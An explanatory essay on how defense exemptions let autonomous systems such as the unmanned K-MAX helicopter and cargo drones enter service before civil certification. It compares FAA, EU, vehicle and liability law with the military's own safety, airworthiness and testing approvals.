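# Defense Exemptions as the First Deployment Path for Autonomous Systems

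## What a defense exemption is and why armed forces are often the first users

A defense exemption, or carve-out, is a rule that excludes military or national-security systems from a law that governs comparable civilian ones. Many autonomous machines first enter real use under such rules, including the unmanned K-MAX helicopter. On 17 December 2011, a K-MAX with nobody on board carried about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to a Marine outpost in Afghanistan in about an hour and a half, according to *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan* (Boling, 2011). The Marines had planned a six-month trial, but it ran for two and a half years. By the time two of the helicopters went home, they had flown more than 1,950 sorties and delivered 4.5 million pounds of cargo, according to Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home*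 (2014). The Marines needed no civil certificate for the pilotless version. Civil approval of a similar aircraft came much later, in March 2024, when China's aviation authority issued its first type certificate for a large electric cargo drone with vertical take-off, according to China Daily's *Unmanned aerial vehicle receives type certificate* (2024).

The two aircraft are only loosely comparable. The Chinese aircraft weighs about 4,400 pounds fully loaded, less than the 6,000 pounds the K-MAX could lift, and its certificate opens the way to commercial operation, which the Marines never sought. The United States has moved more slowly. In August 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2026), which regulates American civil aviation, announced the first test flight of a remotely piloted aircraft in its trial program for new kinds of aircraft. Elroy Air's Chaparral cargo drone made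 the flight from an airport in Houma, Louisiana. The FAA is using these flights to collect data. According to The Next Web's *The FAA just let a pilotless cargo plane fly*, nobody has yet set out how such an aircraft would earn a certificate. The US Army, however, is already paying to develop the same airframe for battlefield supply.

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, making some choices along the way, without a person directing each step. The K-MAX helicopter barely qualifies. Operators could steer it remotely or give it a destination and let it fly there by GPS, but a pilot had to climb in on the ground to start it and shut it down. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, used a stricter definition in its study of autonomy, requiring that the machine be able to put together different courses of action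 and choose among them to reach a goal. People also use the label differently. The FAA called the Chaparral remotely piloted, while Elroy Air's chief executive called the same flights autonomous.

Dual-use means suited to both military and civilian purposes. EU export law applies the term to software and technology as well as goods, according to the EUR-Lex summary. The K-MAX is a dual-use helicopter whose civilian use came first. Kaman Aerospace built it as a piloted helicopter for logging, and Lockheed Martin later adapted it to fly without a pilot.

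### How civilian certification works

Civilian certification is an independent civil authority's approval that a product meets published safety requirements, and it is needed before ordinary use. The standards organization ISO uses "certification" more broadly to mean written assurance from any independent body, governmental or not. In both senses, someone publishes a requirement, the maker provides evidence, and an independent body decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Stricter systems also require monitoring after approval. Aviation has one of the most complete certification systems.

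A company with a new aircraft design first briefs the FAA, which sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet. For novel features, the agency can write special conditions or accept a different measure that gives equal safety. The company then drafts plans stating which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance with each regulation. In testing, the most rigorous phase, the company supplies engineering data and flies the aircraft, while the FAA inspects the prototypes and authorizes and oversees the official flight tests. If the design meets the requirements, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design. A separate production certificate covers the factory's ability to keep building aircraft that match it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The European regulator, EASA, has four, and its *Aircraft certification*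 gives the period for a large aircraft as five years, with possible extensions. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes between five and nine years.

Oversight continues once the aircraft is in service. The certificate holder must tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect it learns of, and the agency can respond with an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule to correct an unsafe condition. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the public can usually comment on a draft first, but an emergency directive goes straight to owners and takes effect at once. Data from service also feeds future standards and designs, according to FAA's *Continued Operational Safety*, so a problem one operator has can lead to a new requirement for later manufacturers.

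Aircraft certification can fail badly. US law lets the FAA delegate some certification work to qualified people inside the manufacturers. The agency spent about five years on Boeing's 737 MAX before approving it in 2017, and its own experts flew tests of MCAS, the automatic function that later pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. An expert panel that Congress required after the crashes made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. The National Academies still count effective certification among the important reasons that major US airlines have a better safety record than any comparable form of public transport.

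A defense exemption removes the civil authority from this sequence. The armed service may still conscientiously write requirements, run tests and track failures. But it does not have to publish the requirements, and the people who judge the evidence belong to the organization that wants the aircraft.

### Why armed forces adopt early

Armed forces are often the first users partly because they will pay for a machine's potential long before it is a finished product. The Navy awarded Lockheed Martin $45.8 million to develop the unmanned K-MAX, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Unmanned Helos Headed For Afghanistan*, and Elroy Air won a $46 million Army contract in August 2026. Elroy Air also reports commercial interest in more than 1,400 aircraft, but The Next Web points out that, by the company's own disclosure, this interest consists of non-binding letters and memorandums that may never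 turn into orders.

Armed forces also judge risk against a worse alternative. The Marines' alternative to a pilotless helicopter was sending trucks over mined roads, so even a fairly unreliable machine could save lives. When one of the helicopters, a K-MAX, crashed on an autonomous delivery in June 2013, nobody was hurt and another replaced it. The CIA, which is not an armed force but has much the same latitude, reacted similarly in the 1990s when the forerunner of the Predator drone crashed in testing. Strickland recalls in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* that the agency's director observed there was no next of kin to notify. The engineers tightened their test procedures and kept to the schedule.

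The Navy's aviation command ran the K-MAX helicopter project, and the Navy issued the flight clearances itself. The helicopter reached Afghanistan within 11 months of the contract award, according to NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system 'reliable'*. The Navy's controls did impose some limits, since the Marines who flew the helicopter listed clearance approvals and safety-zone restrictions among their difficulties.

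Competition with rivals also pushes armed forces to adopt autonomous systems early. The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to speed up its use of autonomy partly to stay ahead of adversaries who would exploit it too. A civil regulator that takes another year to decide on a cargo drone faces no such adversary.

Defense exemptions do not by themselves make armed forces quick to field new systems. In the 1990s a new US military system normally took 11 years to reach the field, longer than a civil type certificate takes. The Predator reached the Balkans in under 19 months because a special demonstration program let it bypass regular acquisition, according to DVIDS's *Predator Demonstrates Worth Over Kosovo*. The Marines put their two K-MAX helicopters into storage in 2014 without having decided what to do with them next. Early use seems to depend on both freedom from civil law and an urgent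 need.

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, starts from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious, regulation causes friction and new systems are expensive to fit into old routines. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception, which Sullivan explains by arguing that the constraints on civilian adoption are weak or missing in the military. A doctor who relies on an unproven tool risks a lawsuit, and a company that rushes out a bad product loses money and reputation, but taxpayers bear the loss when a weapons program fails. In 2025 the Pentagon could sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies and expect some of the money to go to waste.

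A failed prototype can also harm soldiers and civilians near the fighting. Sullivan gives the example of "Test in Ukraine", a program in which the government-backed accelerator Brave1 invites foreign defense firms to develop products on the front line. Its head advertises that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits". Secrecy keeps outsiders from catching errors as they do in civilian life. A judge will notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but nobody outside the military can check how often a classified targeting system is wrong. The Pentagon's AI strategy also states that "speed wins" and directs officials to review the resources of exercises that use AI too little.

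Sullivan is persuasive on secrecy and on who bears the consequences of mistakes. The claim that the military is in "a full sprint" is weaker, because a strategy document is evidence of what leaders want, and the histories of the K-MAX and the Predator show plenty of the inertia that Sullivan attributes to civilian institutions. Strickland recounts that the Pentagon had cancelled the Predator's ancestor, and that its drone office later proposed more than a year of work and at least $100 million for a job that the CIA team did in about six months. The contrast over bystanders is also a matter of degree, because the residents of Houma did not volunteer to live under a test route either, though they can complain to a civil regulator.

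### What "speeding safety" can mean

People who defend exemptions often say that early military use speeds up safety. This claim conflates replacing something more dangerous sooner, learning sooner how the new machine fails, and getting safety rules sooner. A system can deliver one of these benefits without the others.

The K-MAX cargo drone reduced the number of supply convoys on the bomb-infested roads of Helmand province, the Arizona Daily Star reported in 2013. A cargo drone would remove less danger over the Gulf of Mexico, where it would mostly replace piloted helicopters.

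The flights also produced evidence. During the first deployment, of 485 sorties, the helicopter was fully mission capable 90 percent of the time. The crew learned that they needed a remote switch to turn it off, which it lacked, and that the designers had made the controls too simple for trained operators. The flights were too few to establish a crash rate. If the 2,150 flight hours that Defense One gives are the whole total, one crash in that time is statistically compatible (at the usual 95 percent level) with a true rate anywhere between one crash in about 400 hours and one in about 85,000. A civil regulator could hardly base a decision on so wide a range. The Marines presented their findings to about 350 employees of the Navy's own aviation command, and a civil authority learns from such a debriefing only if somebody passes the results on.

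Safety rules are the furthest removed from deployment because someone has to turn the evidence into a published requirement that binds the next manufacturer. Nearly fifteen years after the Marines' first K-MAX delivery in Helmand, the FAA was gathering new data in Louisiana to inform its approach to uncrewed cargo aircraft. The Marines' experience had not produced an established path to civil approval for later aircraft.

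### Two opposed claims

Supporters of defense exemptions see the armed forces as a proving ground, where heavy use reveals a machine's faults before the public encounters it. They can point to July 2013, when the FAA issued type certificates to two small surveillance drones, the ScanEagle and the Puma, clearing the way for the first approved commercial drone operations. The FAA could do so because the military had already accepted both designs, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA approves two small unmanned aircraft for commercial use* (2013). The Matternet M2, the first non-military drone to get an FAA type certificate, received it in 2022 after four years of evaluation, according to AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*. Elroy Air hopes to use the same shortcut on a larger scale. In Autonomy Global's *No Infrastructure Required*, the company argues that each sortie under a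 defense contract, with every deviation recorded, builds evidence that will also satisfy the civil regulator, saving time and money.

Critics answer that exemptions let unproven systems and loose habits spread, and the 2013 certificates can support their argument too. sUAS News' *FAA Certification for ScanEagle* (2013) explains that the rule behind the certificates required the aircraft to stay in the configuration the Defense Department had accepted. That requirement can be read as a sensible way to keep a tested design intact, or as a civil authority relying on the judgment of a customer who bought the drone for war, where losing one matters little. If Sullivan is right about how weak the military's restraints are, the critics' reading is more persuasive, because a long service record would then show that commanders found the machine useful but not how many of its failures anyone recorded.

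Both sides accept that military use often comes early and that machines fail during it. They disagree about whether the record of those failures is honest and becomes public, and whether a civil authority reviews the machines anew before ordinary use begins.

Both claims also assume that the military goes first, and sometimes it does not. The Defense Science Board observed in 2016 that global commercial markets were delivering valuable autonomous capabilities much faster than the Pentagon was. Civil regulators also grant exemptions, and operators flew the M2 commercially under one while the FAA was still evaluating it. The EU AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, governs a technology that companies sold to the public before many armed forces bought it. Where civilians are already early users, a defense exemption does little to protect them from an immature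 product and mainly removes civilian checks on the military version. Both claims can be tested against the histories of drones, aircraft automation, computer networks, self-driving vehicles and commercial AI models, which each moved between military and civilian use by a different route.

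## How aviation, vehicle and liability law exempt military systems

In American aviation law, a defense exemption depends mainly on who operates the aircraft. In American vehicle law it depends on who buys the vehicle, and in European aviation law it depends on what the aircraft is doing at the time. Liability law protects a manufacturer when the government approved the design that caused the harm. These conditions determine when an exemption ends. An Army truck can keep its exemption for life, while an aircraft can lose its exemption from the civil rules within a day.

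### Aircraft: who operates them

Under US law, aircraft flown for government functions, including military ones, are "public aircraft" and are largely exempt from civil airworthiness certification. Congress created the category in the Air Commerce Act of 1926. According to the FAA's *Public Aircraft Operations*, a 2026 draft circular, Congress intended to exempt government aircraft from airworthiness requirements and pilot qualification rules, but not from air traffic rules. FAA circulars are guidance and have no legal force.

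The FAA does not apply its rules on aircraft certification, pilot certification, maintenance or inspection to public aircraft. Regulations written for "civil aircraft" generally do not apply to them either, including the basic ban on flying an aircraft that is not airworthy. Public aircraft must still follow the operating rules that protect other air traffic, such as those on minimum altitudes and right of way, although the traffic rules have included a military exception to the requirement to broadcast position. The government body that runs the flight is primarily responsible for airworthiness. For drones, it may set and certify its own standards for the aircraft and for its pilots' qualifications and health.

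Under section 40125 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, an aircraft that the armed forces own, operate or charter can qualify as a public aircraft in three ways. The simplest is to fly in accordance with Title 10, which governs the armed forces, and the FAA lets the services decide which flights do. An aircraft can also qualify by performing a governmental function under certain other laws, including those on the Coast Guard and the National Guard, if it does not carry people or goods for pay. A chartered aircraft qualifies if the Secretary of Defense designates its operation as required in the national interest. National Guard aircraft qualify only while the Defense Department directly controls them.

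An aircraft's legal status depends on the purpose of the flight as well as the operator, and the FAA expects the parties to determine that status for each flight. An agency that owns a surplus military aircraft without a civil certificate may fly it on government business but may not accept payment for a flight. A certified aircraft that was altered outside its approved design during public service, or maintained outside a program the FAA accepts, needs a conformity inspection before it returns to civil work. These rules create a real barrier between military and civilian use, but the FAA relies on the parties to classify each flight correctly and warns that government bodies can conduct civil flights without realizing it.

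Public aircraft status applies only in US airspace, so the Marines did not need it to fly the pilotless K-MAX helicopter in Afghanistan. They would have needed both that status and FAA permission to fly it over an American town.

### Certificates of Waiver or Authorization

A drone with nobody on board cannot meet the air traffic rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA therefore requires specific authority for drone flights outside active restricted, prohibited or warning areas, according to its *Notice UAS 7210.891*. For a public aircraft, that authority is a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization.

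An operator applies to the FAA for a certificate covering one specific activity. The agency's air traffic branch reviews the plan and the technical details, adds whatever limits it thinks necessary and usually answers within 60 days, according to the FAA's *Certificates of Waiver or Authorization (COA)*. In 2009, the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* explained that each certificate covered a particular drone, purpose and area. The agency aimed to match the safety of piloted aircraft, usually by keeping the drone away from populated areas and having somebody watch it from the ground or from another aircraft. The *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* that the FAA issued to the Interior Department in 2016 for small drones bound the department to its provisions and to every regulation that the FAA had not specifically waived.

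Sixty days is short compared with the years a type certificate takes. The agency can move quickly because its reviewers consider whether one operation in one place will endanger other users of the airspace, and need not find the design sound enough for general use. If they have doubts about the aircraft, they can keep it away from people. This is a sensible way to limit the harm an unproven drone can do, but a service can hold such certificates for years without any civil finding about the aircraft itself. The certificates can still give the civil authority some evidence about failures. The FAA (2025) mentions required monthly reports of accidents and incidents in describing its online application system.

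### Vehicles: who buys them

The federal motor vehicle safety standards are US rules on brakes, lights, mirrors, crash protection and similar matters. Under 49 CFR 571.7(c), none of them applies to a vehicle or item of equipment that a manufacturer builds for the US armed forces to contract specifications and sells directly to them. The exemption does not cover an ordinary pickup that a base buys from a dealer, or a vehicle that a company develops for the Army but sells new to a private security firm. An exempt truck remains exempt however soldiers later use it, including on public highways.

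This exemption removes less oversight than the public aircraft rule because road vehicles receive less oversight to begin with. The United States does not issue type certificates for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. The exemption therefore frees an Army supplier from published standards, not from a government review before sale. It still helps makers of autonomous trucks considerably, because several of the standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. A civilian maker whose truck has no place for a driver must meet those standards or obtain an exemption, while an Army supplier needs only the Army's agreement in the contract.

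The vehicle exemption is also harder to undo when equipment leaves military service. The federal ban on selling vehicles that do not meet safety standards applies only until the first sale to a user, so a surplus Army truck can pass to a private buyer without ever meeting them. State authorities decide whether the new owner may register it for the road. Federal vehicle law has no equivalent of the conformity inspection that a public aircraft may have to pass before it does civil work.

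### Europe: what the aircraft is doing

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation safety, does not apply to aircraft while they carry out military, customs, police, firefighting, border control or similar activities. The activity must be in the public interest, under the control and responsibility of a member state, and carried out by a public authority or someone acting on its behalf. The exclusion lasts only as long as the activity, so a military design alone does not qualify an aircraft. A private company's aircraft can qualify while it does such work for a public authority. The exemption in the EU AI Act also depends on how a system is used.

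The EU regulation requires member states to ensure that the flights it excludes are carried out with due regard for its safety objectives and, where appropriate, stay safely separated from other aircraft. The American definition of public aircraft includes no general safety duty. A member state can also choose to place some of the excluded activities under parts of the EU rules. How much protection these provisions add depends on the state, because the duty is broad and EASA does not have to approve the excluded aircraft.

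### Liability: who chose the design

The prospect of paying damages after an accident gives a manufacturer reason to design carefully even where no regulator checks the work beforehand. Two Supreme Court decisions have changed that incentive for military equipment.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for harm that its employees negligently cause. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court considered three soldiers' cases together. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, allegedly because of a defective heating plant, and another had died after treatment by Army surgeons. In the third case, surgeons had removed a towel marked as Army medical department property from a discharged soldier's stomach. The Court held that the government is not liable under the Act for injuries to service members that arise from activity "incident to service".

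The Federal Tort Claims Act contains no exception for injuries incident to military service. The Supreme Court created one in *Feres v. United States* (1950). The act does exclude claims from wartime combat, which could suggest that Congress meant to allow others, and the justices conceded that no conclusion on the point could be "above challenge". They reasoned that no private person commands an army, so private law offers no comparable liability. They also thought it senseless for a soldier's rights to depend on the state where the Army happened to send him, and noted that Congress already provided compensation. One widow was due more than $22,000 in benefits, while the most she could have sought under Illinois law was $15,000. None of the ruling's policy reasons appears in the act's text, according to *The Feres Doctrine, Part I* (2025).

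The Feres doctrine protects the government, but not the manufacturer, from lawsuits by injured service members. On its own, it gives the manufacturer more reason to be careful, because an injured service member has nobody else to sue. The military pays no damages to its own members when a dangerous machine it accepted injures them, so it has less reason to be careful.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* arose from the death of David Boyle, a Marine copilot who survived the crash of his CH-53D helicopter off Virginia Beach in April 1983 but could not get out and drowned. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), a law review article, explains that his family could not sue the government or the officials who had approved the helicopter's specifications. His father therefore sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, which made it useless under water pressure, and that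 other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court recognized a government contractor defense by a 5–4 vote. State law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, a judgment for which the Federal Tort Claims Act already shields the government. It also reasoned that suppliers held liable for such designs would raise their prices, passing the cost on to the government.

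The government contractor defense gives manufacturers a reason to show officials detailed designs and disclose known dangers. The majority in Boyle v. United Technologies required the warning because a company could otherwise keep its contract and avoid liability by staying quiet. But the requirement covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never runs the test that would expose a defect has nothing to disclose and can keep its protection. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the defense would hold however blatant the defect, as long as the contractor missed it, and that the government's approval might amount to "a rubber stamp" from an official without the expertise to notice. The majority rejected a stricter rule that would have required a contractor that helped design the equipment to also tell the government about safer alternatives it could reasonably have known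 of, partly to avoid discouraging contractors from taking part in design.

The majority in Boyle v. United Technologies limited the government contractor defense in ways that matter for autonomous systems. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, and the manufacturer cannot use the defense. State law also doesn't conflict with a contract that fixes an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, because the supplier can meet both the contract and the state's safety duty. A contract that requires a drone to land within a few meters of a target, but leaves the navigation software to the company, resembles the air conditioner contract. If the software fails, the company could struggle to show that the government had approved the faulty feature.

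The Supreme Court confirmed these limits in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries in 2016 when a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised the man properly. The Court held, six to three, that federal law did not bar Hencely's suit because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he complained of. Justice Alito dissented, objecting that state courts would end up judging security arrangements on a base in an active war zone. Because the case concerned a service contract rather than an equipment purchase, it bears directly on companies that fly drones for the Army.

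### One cargo drone under three operators

Suppose a manufacturer builds a cargo drone that has no civil certificate, and the drone makes the same trip across ordinary American airspace three times, each time for a different operator.

A drone that soldiers fly for the Army under Title 10 is a public aircraft. The Army decides whether it is safe enough and who may fly it. The FAA controls its use of shared airspace through a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, which might, for example, route it around a town. If the drone falls on a soldier at work, Feres bars a suit against the government. Feres covers only service members, so a farmer hurt under the route can sue the government over an Army operator's negligence, though not over the Army's choice of design. The manufacturer can use the Boyle defense against either the soldier or the farmer if it meets the three conditions.

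When a contractor owns a drone and flies it under an Army charter, doing Army business does not by itself make the flight public. The Secretary of Defense must designate it, and the FAA treats the flight as civil until the agency receives notice. A contractor that flies an uncertified drone before then risks enforcement. The FAA advises contractors to obtain a written declaration from the government and file a copy with the local FAA office, or else refuse the contract. The designation requirement would not apply if the Army owned the drone and hired the contractor only to operate it under Title 10.

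Once the flight has public status, the Army takes over primary responsibility for oversight. If the contract requires the company to hold a civil operating certificate, the FAA does not enforce that requirement on public flights. The FAA's *Public Aircraft Operations* (2018) said the agency does not oversee public flights under such a contract, but the 2026 draft says it keeps some oversight because some of its rules still apply.

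Congress has also narrowed the exemption. A 2024 law keeps civilian-owned aircraft with restricted-category certificates under the FAA's maintenance and operating rules even on public flights. The ScanEagle and Puma drones received this limited kind of certificate in 2013. A contractor whose drone has one can therefore face more civil oversight on an Army job than a rival whose drone has no certificate.

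The contractor's employees are neither soldiers nor federal officials, so if one of them steers the drone into the farmer's barn, the farmer can sue the contractor. A soldier injured in the crash can sue it too. After Hencely, the company cannot rely on the Army contract alone and would have to show that the Army ordered or authorized the specific conduct that caused the harm.

On the last trip the contractor carries packages for a parcel firm. The contractor is now moving goods for pay and performing no government function, so the drone is a civil aircraft and needs civil approval for flights that were lawful without it for the Army. The FAA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023) listed the available routes as a special airworthiness certificate, a restricted-category type certificate, or an individual exemption combined with a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization. Even with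 an exemption, the FAA decides whether the flight is safe enough, whereas the Army made that judgment for its own flights. The drone's Army flight hours may serve as evidence, but they do not replace FAA approval.

The manufacturer also loses the Boyle defense when it sells to a parcel firm, because the defense protects the government's interest in its own purchases. Brennan made the same comparison about the escape hatch, arguing that Boyle's family could have sued under Virginia law if the manufacturer had designed it for a commercial firm. A defect that costs the manufacturer nothing while it sells only to the Army could become very expensive once it sells to parcel firms, so it has a reason to look for such defects before entering the civilian market. If it finds one, the warning condition in Boyle gives it a reason to tell the Army too.

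## How the military approves its own systems

When the Army flies a cargo drone as a public aircraft, the Army decides whether the drone is safe enough. In the United States, up to four checks, all carried out by Defense Department personnel, replace the civil certificate. Engineers list the hazards, and an official formally accepts those that remain. Airworthiness specialists compare the aircraft with a set of design criteria. Testers outside the development program try the system with the troops who will use it. Weapons that choose their own targets usually also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials, but an unarmed cargo drone does not.

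### Signing for hazards

MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, is the Defense Department's standard for system safety. Engineers on a program identify the ways the system could cause harm and rate each hazard. To reduce the risk, they have five options, in order of preference. They can design the hazard out, change the design to make it less likely or less severe, add protective devices, add warning devices, or use signs, procedures and training. The last group ranks lowest because it depends on people remembering what to do. The engineers then rate the remaining risk, and a named official decides whether to use the system despite it. The official's signed decision to do so is called risk acceptance.

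The rating combines severity and probability. A hazard belongs in a severity category if it could cause either the injuries or the monetary loss listed. The standard also has a scale for environmental damage, which is not in the table.

| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
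| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

Engineers estimate probability over the life of one item, such as a single aircraft. The numerical bands below come from an example in the standard's appendix, and a program may use other definitions if its service approves them.

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
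|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only the service's top acquisition official, the component acquisition executive, may accept a High risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, may accept a Serious risk, and the program manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree.

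The standard doesn't prohibit any level of risk in the table. A service can field a machine that is likely to kill someone during its lifetime if the acquisition executive signs off and the users agree. The standard allows this because a commander may need a dangerous machine to avoid something worse. Approval therefore depends on who accepts the risk, whereas a civil type certificate depends on whether the design meets published requirements.

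The money thresholds also make the system lenient toward cheap drones. If a $50,000 drone flies where it can't hurt anyone, its loss counts as negligible, and the program manager can accept the risk however often it crashes. The same drone could kill someone if it flew over a town, so the hazard there would be rated catastrophic. The rating therefore depends heavily on where the engineers assume the drone will fly, and it can be badly wrong if a unit later uses it elsewhere.

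Software is assessed separately because nobody can estimate from past data how often new software will fail. MIL-STD-882E grades software by the harm it could cause and how much control it has. The highest grade of control, autonomous, covers software that runs potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else can intervene to prevent an accident. If such software could kill someone, engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. An acquisition program that hasn't finished this work must either complete it or seek acceptance of a High risk.

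This rule is awkward for machine learning. Engineers can't tell from a neural network's code when it will mistake a tractor for a truck, because its behavior depends on numbers set in training. On a strict reading, a drone that relies on such a network to avoid killing people should go to the acquisition executive, however well it has done in trials.

### A comparison with airliners

For large airliners, the FAA requires each kind of catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the safety record of earlier airliners, which had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a design has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among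 them.

Suppose a military aircraft has a planned life of 10,000 flight hours and one possible catastrophic failure, which exactly meets the airliner benchmark of one in a billion per flight hour. The probability of that failure over the aircraft's life is 1 in 100,000. This falls in the remote band, so the risk is Serious and a program executive officer must sign for it.

The remote band extends up to 1 in 1,000. Dividing that by 10,000 hours gives one failure in ten million hours, a hundred times worse than the airliner benchmark. The risk is still rated Serious, and the same officer signs off on it. A single hazard at that rate would use up the whole allowance that civil regulators divide among a hundred hazards. A failure counts as improbable only if it is rarer than one in ten billion hours, which is ten times stricter than the airliner benchmark.

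The result also depends on how long the aircraft is meant to last. A drone built for 500 hours can have a failure rate of nearly one in 500,000 hours, about 2,000 times the airliner benchmark, and still be in the remote band. Fleet size matters too. If each of a hundred aircraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one in the fleet is almost 10 percent. At the airliner benchmark, it would be 0.1 percent over the same 10,000-hour lives.

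By this comparison, an official who accepts a Serious risk can be accepting a hazard as small as the FAA allows in an airliner or one a hundred times larger. Military aircraft don't necessarily crash a hundred times as often as airliners, because the top of the band is the worst rate that fits the label and a program can do much better. Besides setting a rate, the FAA does not let any single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe. In an airliner, "catastrophic" usually means losing the aircraft with many people aboard, while under the military standard it can mean one death or the loss of an empty $10 million drone. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing such a drone may be acceptable if it keeps a convoy off a mined road.

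Testers cannot verify either figure by flying an aircraft before it enters service. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in ten million hours, they would need about 30 million flight hours without a failure, and for once in a billion hours they would need about three billion. The Marines' K-MAX helicopters flew about 2,150 hours. Engineers instead calculate such rates from the failure records of individual parts and the backups in the design. They have no comparable records for new navigation software trained on examples, so the probability rating for an autonomous function is often an expert's judgment.

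### Airworthiness criteria

The armed services draw their design criteria for crewed and uncrewed aircraft from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. Its subjects include structures, engines, flight controls, electrical systems, software, maintenance and weapons carriage. For each criterion, it gives a standard, ways to show compliance, and references to related military documents and FAA regulations. A program selects the criteria that fit its aircraft and agrees on them with the service's airworthiness authority. Engineers then collect evidence for each criterion from analysis, inspection and tests.

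A military airworthiness approval is an armed service's own finding that an aircraft is safe enough for a stated use. In the Air Force, it can be a military type certificate or a more limited flight release. The Navy issues flight clearances, as it did for the K-MAX.

This process resembles FAA certification, and the selected criteria are also called the certification basis. But the handbook is guidance, and a program can tailor or omit its criteria if the authority agrees. Where an aircraft falls short of a criterion, the engineers can rate the shortfall as a hazard under MIL-STD-882E and ask the appropriate official to accept the risk. That official can knowingly accept a lower level of safety, while the FAA may accept only an equally safe alternative. Airworthiness engineers have some independence within their service because they generally do not report to the manager whose program they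 judge.

### Operational testing and the cuts of 2025

An operational test is a trial of a system by its intended users under realistic conditions, judged by someone other than the developer. Each service has its own test organization, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above these organizations. Congress created the director's office in 1983 because it doubted that the services were testing their own weapons honestly. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapons program may not go beyond limited production until it has finished its operational test and the director has reported the results. The office is the Defense Department's closest equivalent to a civil certifier, although the director cannot stop the purchase and smaller programs can avoid the office's oversight.

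Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The order left the office with one senior executive and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would improve the armed forces' lethality and readiness. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a temporary government funding law paused them in November. Staffing later partly recovered.

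The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the lost positions included the officers who assess individual weapons programs. It warned that the testing office would struggle to provide effective oversight if the shortages continued. The changes affected oversight of 173 weapons programs, according to Legis1. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

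These cuts weaken hazard assessment as well as the final test. Program engineers estimate the probability of each hazard, and a realistic trial by someone else is one of the few ways to discover that an estimate was too optimistic. The accidents that later exposed weak self-regulation in the services show why that matters. The services still have their own test organizations, but the office that checks their work has fewer people to do it. This does not prove that any particular system is unsafe.

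### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a review for weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or mines. The K-MAX would not have needed this review, and neither would a surveillance drone, however autonomous.

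A weapon covered by the review requirement must pass two reviews, one before formal development begins and one before troops receive it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. A service can build an autonomous weapon and test it in laboratory work and field experiments before either review, without these officials' approval.

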